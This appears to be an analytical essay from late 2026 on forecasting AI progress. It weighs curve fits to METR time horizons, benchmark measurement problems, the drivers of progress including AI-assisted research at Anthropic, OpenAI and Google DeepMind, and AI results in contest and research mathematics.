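A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the single curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. METR published this estimate in December, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model is not among the paper's 15. The estimate's interval extended down to 110 minutes, so one could still have dismissed it as a lucky result.

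That was much harder with Claude Opus 4.6. METR added it on 20 February, and its corrected time horizon estimate is 12 hours, with an interval whose lower end is 5 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the implied ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about 5 hours.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". METR's measurements came about two weeks later, but the verdict is fair for the single curve.

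The two-part model took longer to test because its forecast matched METR's trend until July. After the inflection point in June 2026, the reasoning part could at most double. METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of about 5 hours for that summer, so the plateau should be around 10 hours, perhaps slightly more with gains from the base model. By November, the newest AI models had reached about a working week (40 hours) on METR's new tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fourfold difference.

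Ge and colleagues themselves asked for later data to decide between the forecasts, and so far those data fit the exponential better. A defender of the model could reply that a new breakthrough arrived in 2026, which the model always allowed for, but without a definition of a breakthrough fixed in advance, they could say the same about any result.

Their warning about fragile forecasts has held up better than their curves. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, also used data that ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but it measured how long a task can be before a model becomes less reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, growth looked faster than exponential. People have found a plateau, a steady exponential and an acceleration in nearly the same test results.

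### Testing curves on later data

A better way to choose a curve is to fit each candidate to the early data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves. It fitted them to the first few AI models, scored their predictions for later ones, added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after the last model in each fit.

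On three of Epoch AI's four measures, including METR's time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This supports one part of the Pennsylvania argument, that reasoning changed the trend, but there was no sign of the benefit running out. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

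The test has two weaknesses as evidence against a plateau. Two of the eight curves could bend downwards, but none had a ceiling. Six months is also a short time. In the worked example, the exponential reaches 23 hours after 18 months and the curve with the 100-hour ceiling reaches 19, a difference that METR's measurements could hardly detect. The curve that does best over six months is a good choice for the next six months but a much less certain one for the next five years.

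### Knowing that a curve must bend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a "hall of fame" of misidentified sigmoids, ahead of the solar and birth-rate forecasts. AI progress must level off eventually, but it could do so before or after AI reaches some dangerous level. Someone who expects it to level off before then should therefore either model the process, with numbers for things like data centres and better algorithms, or explain why the trend should end sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

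Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who treat "every exponential becomes a sigmoid" as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that AI progress will continue. He chose forecasts that had failed, so they cannot show how often people who predict a bend are wrong. His post also includes a case where they would have been right. As in the Pennsylvania model, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next generation.

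Lindy's law also predicts only that a trend will change, and the change could be a speed-up. The odds it gives depend on which trend one means. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. At the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, that is 3.3 years. The long-run trend was seven years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives it a 68% chance of lasting that long. At the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would take only 1.7 years, but the faster trend was only about two years old, so the rule gives it a lower chance, 54%, of lasting long enough.

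Alexander would rather rely on an understanding of the process than on any such rule, but he thinks forecasters only partly understand the process. They are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and they do not know why models improve so regularly as they get larger.

### What one doubling means

METR also has to choose a curve when it turns a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. In March it tried about a dozen alternatives to its usual curve and reported that reasonable choices lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's usual curve with a different one on a collection of mathematical programming problems.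 The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude. According to the study, METR's curve is convenient but does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder.

METR's usual curve assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

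log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β is the slope that all models share. The spline f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and can take any shape that never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula gives the shared-slope curve that did best in METR's comparison.

A second version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, to give each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that each take people an hour can differ in how hard they are for AI. It also allows for the fact that a model's repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. All the attempts agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%.

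To check the fits, Nguyen and Fithian held back about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results for those families. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, mostly because they made better predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. A doubling of the horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and a model that reached 15 minutes might have been only slightly better at tasks of any length.

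Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured growth is exponential. Their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. That makes the steady trend more credible as a trend in ability, but it also makes the values in minutes less reliable, especially for models of the GPT-4 era.

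METR's tasks in this data set stop at 30 hours, and nobody has measured how ability converts to time horizon beyond that point. A forecast date for the one-month horizon depends on this conversion as well as on how fast ability grows. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long tasks, a small improvement in ability will carry the horizon from a week to a month very quickly. If they are much more difficult, the horizon will seem to stall while models keep improving at the same rate.

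### How little evidence the trends share

Many forecasters would rather predict capability from computing power, which they can partly foresee, than from the date. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, but audited the data instead. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon.

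The gaps are systematic. All of METR's time horizons in the sample are for closed models, whose developers do not release the model itself. But 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, have no estimate of their training compute. All 35 open models have compute estimates but no time horizons. A line fitted to the seven models that have both would show little about whether computing power, better methods or something else drove the improvement.

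Costa also compared the horizons of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test. If the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same factor, the slope of new horizons against old on logarithmic scales would be 1. It was 1.206 (confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model with twice another's horizon on the old tasks would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones. That difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, most of the way to the 131 days that METR found after the revision. Joining old results to new ones without a correction can therefore make a change of test look like faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

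With other benchmarks, even the direction of the distortion can be unclear. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found a slope of 1.31 with raw percentages but 0.98 with log-odds. The first slope suggests that the new test spreads models further apart, while the second suggests almost no change.

Most of the measurements also come from one source. METR produced 52 of the 71 in the audit, which Costa calculates is as concentrated as having fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's choice of tasks biases its results, all 52 may share that bias, so agreement among them doesn't rule it out. The exact share applies only to Costa's sample, because he selected systems for his planned analysis and did not try to list every release. But METR is also prominent in the forecasts themselves, which suggests that dependence on one source is a real problem.

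### What gets measured

The tasks used to test AI are not a random sample of the work people do. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 blog post, argues that benchmarks almost always measure what is easy to measure. It cites METR's ratings of how "messy" its longer tasks are, which averaged 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

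Tasks that a computer can score are easy to run thousands of times, which makes them attractive for both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Kwa says in the same METR note that companies can turn anything with automatic scoring into a training exercise, and that they train heavily on such exercises. This makes it hard to build an automatically scored test that does not overestimate performance in real work. The tests and the training favour the same skills, so scores can rise quickly even if other skills improve slowly.

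Benchmark builders also prefer tasks that will soon help tell models apart. Kwa writes that METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one to two years, and he accepts that this could bias the selection. A task that looks out of reach for a decade is unlikely to be included, even if a person could do it quickly.

Suppose AI always fails at a fifth of real tasks, whatever their length, and METR's test leaves all of these out. To succeed on half of all real tasks, a model would have to succeed on 62.5% of the tasks in the test. On METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that would cut the model's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 2 hours. If the missing share stayed at a fifth and later models' curves had similar slopes, their horizons would shrink by about the same factor, so the growth rate would stay about the same. If longer projects contain more of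 the missing kind of work, such as negotiating with other people, true growth would be slower than measured growth.

Finally, people stop using benchmarks that models have mastered. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a gain of only 0.88 units raises the score on a benchmark with a slope of 5 from 10% to 90%. At the 0.55 units a year that they measured, this takes about 19 months. Researchers then replace the benchmark with a harder one, on which scores start low and soon climb. So at any time, models are improving fast on most of the benchmarks in use, and the charts together will look like rapid progress even if the underlying rate has fallen.

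Selection can also hide progress. Until November 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the strongest models reliably, so some of those models had no published horizon. A trend line through the remaining models would more likely have been too low than too high.

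## Compute, algorithms and AI-assisted research as drivers of the trend

A forecaster who knows what drives AI progress can ask whether those causes will last. No choice of curve can settle how long AI will keep improving at its present rate. A trend that depends on growing investment may continue for as long as investors keep funding it, while one that depends on a single new technique will probably slow once companies have made most of the improvements the technique allows.

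Companies train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at tasks such as coding and mathematics. Companies can improve both stages with more computing power (compute) and better algorithms. AI now helps their researchers with much of this work. Companies can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

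Gains from compute and algorithms multiply. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful every year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If training compute grew only twofold a year and algorithms improved as before, there would be about 2.6 doublings a year, or 28% fewer.

### Why more compute brings smaller gains

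Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute. They measure improvement by the loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. A simple version is

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in pretraining, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and it is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

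Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0, of which 0.5 can never be removed, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the removable loss that remains. Three such increases would lower the loss to 0.95, then 0.905, then about 0.865. Each step needs ten times as much compute as the last but lowers the loss by less. Scaling laws therefore imply that if compute grows exponentially and nothing else changes, the loss will fall more and more slowly.

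The growth of compute has limits. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and quadrupled that amount every year would be spending about $1 trillion after five years. Cheaper chips would delay this limit, but data centres also need electricity, and new power plants and grid connections take years to build.

Better algorithms let a company reach the same loss with less compute. They include changes to a model's design, better selection of training text and more efficient use of chips. Progress could slow because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, testing ideas takes compute, and good training text is limited. It could speed up if AI can suggest and test ideas much faster than people.

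### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. Their loss, which the post calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. At a loss of 0.8, that number is 2.2.

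Two days later, METR published a calculation from the same figures, which measure how well 13 models predict OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

More compute alone could hardly produce such a change. Under the formula above, a company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have to increase it more than 16,000-fold a year (4⁷) to make the loss fall seven times as fast.

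A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, notes that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined a backlog of ideas with compute it had not yet used for pretraining. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

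The record supports this view. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It had fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly the total fall that a slope of 0.022 a year gives for the period up to February 2026. So pretraining improved a lot, stalled, and then improved a lot again, rather than improving slowly and steadily for three years. Over the full four years, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, that average may be a better guide to the future than either of METR's lines.

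Some of the stall may also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the later models could look worse than they are. But a change in 2024 would not explain a fall that began in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement could account for the shape of the whole graph, though thezvi doubts it.

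Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

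That omission matters a great deal for the trend in time horizons. METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5 while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, so most of the gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Epoch AI cautions that it is hard to say how much each change contributed, because within the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning.

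Reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it used little compute. If it takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply that amount by 100 and only double the total. Reinforcement learning then uses as much compute as pretraining, and another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the company's supply of chips. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites the scaling of reinforcement learning as one way companies can improve models with a fraction of their training compute, and gives a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess. Results on METR's newest tasks show no slowdown yet.

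A lack of suitable training tasks could also slow this driver. WeirdML V2 was the one benchmark where Epoch AI found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the gains depend on how closely a task resembles the training. Reliable automatic grading for messier work would widen the range of tasks that companies could train on.

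Giving a model more compute for each answer has a different limit, the price of the answer. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months but the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three. After a year, the model handles tasks eight times as long for sixteen times the money, so it costs twice as much per hour of human work replaced. If this continued, the model would eventually cost more than the person, though cheaper chips and more efficient models would delay that point. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this kind of scaling is probably not the main explanation of recent progress. A reader's comment on the post proposes checking this by comparing the two doubling times.

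### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic progress, and staff surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

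METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that the newest data points include three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. These models affect the result, since an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

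The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

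METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Steady growth in compute helps to produce steady progress, but it can't explain a change in the rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

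In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Overall progress could still be only about twice as fast. If half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and half into training runs that it cannot shorten, progress is 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, progress would only double in speed, unless AI also found ways to get more from each run.

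Self-reports are weak evidence. In METR's (2026) May survey of AI users, respondents estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

The amount of code produced is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies more than twice the effective output per researcher, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Doubling researchers' output would also not double the rate of progress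 if experiments have to wait for compute.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

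Readers can partly check the speed-up because public models have public scores. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and came away convinced. Readers can hardly check the cause of the speed-up, because the 80% figure is a subjective estimate based on evidence that outsiders can't see.

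METR's figure is also relevant to a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

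### Other explanations of the speed-up

Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in the same scores to Claude Mythos's much larger training run, since larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. This is probably true, but readers have to trust METR on the point in dispute.

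A more serious challenge comes from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had one similar doubling a year later. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

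This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which gives more weight to mathematics. This could also explain why estimates differ.

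If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies that use coding agents heavily should speed up too. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index for the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, but that could be because OpenAI was catching up.

### Google DeepMind and the role of spending

Google DeepMind's experience was quite different from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the laboratory's October report, which found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

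Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. AI may be offsetting diminishing returns elsewhere, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. But his interview remark, which gave no figure, is weaker evidence than a measured index.

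The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending explains much of the gain in AI's capabilities. METR's result does not refute them, because it rules out only faster growth in training compute, and companies can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and AI agents. Spending on agents also counts as AI-assisted research, so the two explanations overlap. If progress depends on budgets that rise every year, it will slow when investors stop funding the increases, but it could continue on a flat budget if AI makes each dollar of research more productive.

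### Extrapolating when the rate has changed

METR's report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives a reason to find a large speed-up surprising. With diminishing returns and a heavy dependence on compute, some other input would have to grow a great deal to cause one. AI labour could be that input, and its growth could be self-reinforcing because better models supply more of it.

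Whether AI-assisted research makes progress accelerate depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than the work required grows. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability takes 50% more research than the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 75% as long (1.5/2). If the first doubling took four months, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 16 months, so something else, such as the supply of chips, would have to become the limit. If each doubling makes research only 30% faster, the next takes 15% longer (1.5/1.3) and progress slows even as AI does more of the work, so a large contribution from AI is not enough to show that progress will accelerate.

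METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that was likely to prevent further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information. It also said its estimate could be too low, because AI now does more of the research and the index has at times understated real-world progress. Mathematics scores, for instance, have not started rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

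A forecaster who extends a trend line has to choose which period's rate to use. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Over two years, the newer rate adds about 58 points and the older rate about 30. The older rate will be much too slow if AI's help with research persists, and the newer rate will be too fast if Anthropic was catching up.

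Someone who extended the old trend in OpenAI's loss record in February 2026 would have been wrong by about 0.1 in November, or more than four years of progress at the old rate. Extending the new trend will eventually fail too, though it may take longer. A loss of 0.8 falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in about five years, which is impossible because no model can predict every token with certainty.

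## Mathematics: from competitions to open problems

In July 2025, AI models reached the gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest for high-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet METR found that scores on mathematics benchmarks had not started to rise much faster. These results could come from faster progress, or from steady progress that has reached the level of research problems.

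### Contests

In 2021, AI systems still struggled with simple word problems from primary school (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Developers later moved on to high-school contests such as the AIME, an American exam whose answers are whole numbers. Past questions are a poor test because the answers may be in the models' training data. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests as soon as the questions come out, found strong signs that this had happened with the 2024 AIME.

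The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder. Contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, Google's AI solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. A year later, unreleased models from Google and OpenAI both solved the same five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Public models did much worse, with the best scoring just under 40% in MathArena's test.

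Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a good case that the gold medals were not the leap they appeared to be. The US team's coach rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems AI solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the one it missed was rated 50. Google's models had already solved a problem rated 30 that May and one rated 40 in 2024. Because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, it could hardly reveal a new ability. It did show better reliability, since each model had only one submission and made no logical slips in five proofs.

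In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models had earned perfect scores under the IMO's official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. An investor gave the problems to four other models and reported 42 out of 42 for each, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The IMO is therefore saturated as a test of AI.

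### FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of hundreds of new problems by expert mathematicians, to give scores more room to rise. Many of the problems take a specialist hours, and some take days. At first, no leading model solved even 2% of the benchmark. By October 2025, AI models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

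That figure counts every problem that any model solved in any run, so it is higher than any single model's score. On the hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% over two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the test's 48 problems and their solutions.

The highest achievable score on FrontierMath turned out to be lower than people thought. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10%. In June 2026, it found errors in a third of them (Miller, 2026, *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*). A model that answers correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so part of any slowdown in scores near the top may come from errors in the test.

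### First Proof

Research mathematicians spend much of their time trying to prove statements that nobody has proved. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, comes closer to testing this. Its problems arose in the contributors' own research, and the contributors had solved them but kept the proofs private, so models could not have memorised the solutions.

In the first round, in February 2026, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI used an unreleased model with some human involvement. It says in *First Proof submissions* that at least five of its proofs are probably correct, and it retracts a sixth. The organisers did not grade this round or check how much people had helped.

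Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second round themselves, as reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They gave four systems 24 hours and no human help, and two or three experts graded each anonymised proof. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The models did best on problems similar to published results, and tended to write out the routine steps in great detail while skipping over the hardest ones.

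In the October round, the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in June, and that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and has them check the work. It cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. A harness does not always help, since MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

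Ten problems are too few to measure a growth rate. If two systems of equal ability solved 16 of 20 problems between them, the later one would lead by at least nine to seven about 29% of the time by luck. The limit on the length of the human proof also rose from five pages in February to eight in June and twelve in October, which suggests that the problems got harder and that the scores understate the improvement. The organisers tested the June problems on several models beforehand and kept only those that the models failed, so a later round with the same procedure would start from a harder set.

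### Open problems

An open problem is one with no known solution, though people sometimes overlook an old solution. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that GPT-5.2 had solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. Ten days later the pair had a real success with another of his problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts.

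The first result of historic importance came on 20 May 2026. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" had a human written it.

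In July, an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems.

The Navier–Stokes result of 8 September settles one version of a Millennium Prize problem. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without a force is still open, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*, the prize rules allow the version with a force, but some mathematicians think it avoids the question they had in mind.

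About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem together. Aaronson estimates that the computing cost at least $15 million. He says everyone involved agrees that the proof builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in recent years.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. In one paper, the model proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Most of the results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, much less than the Navier–Stokes proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired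 14. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the approach, which extends a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Claude supplied crucial steps and by the end "far outpaced" him, according to his statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

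The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

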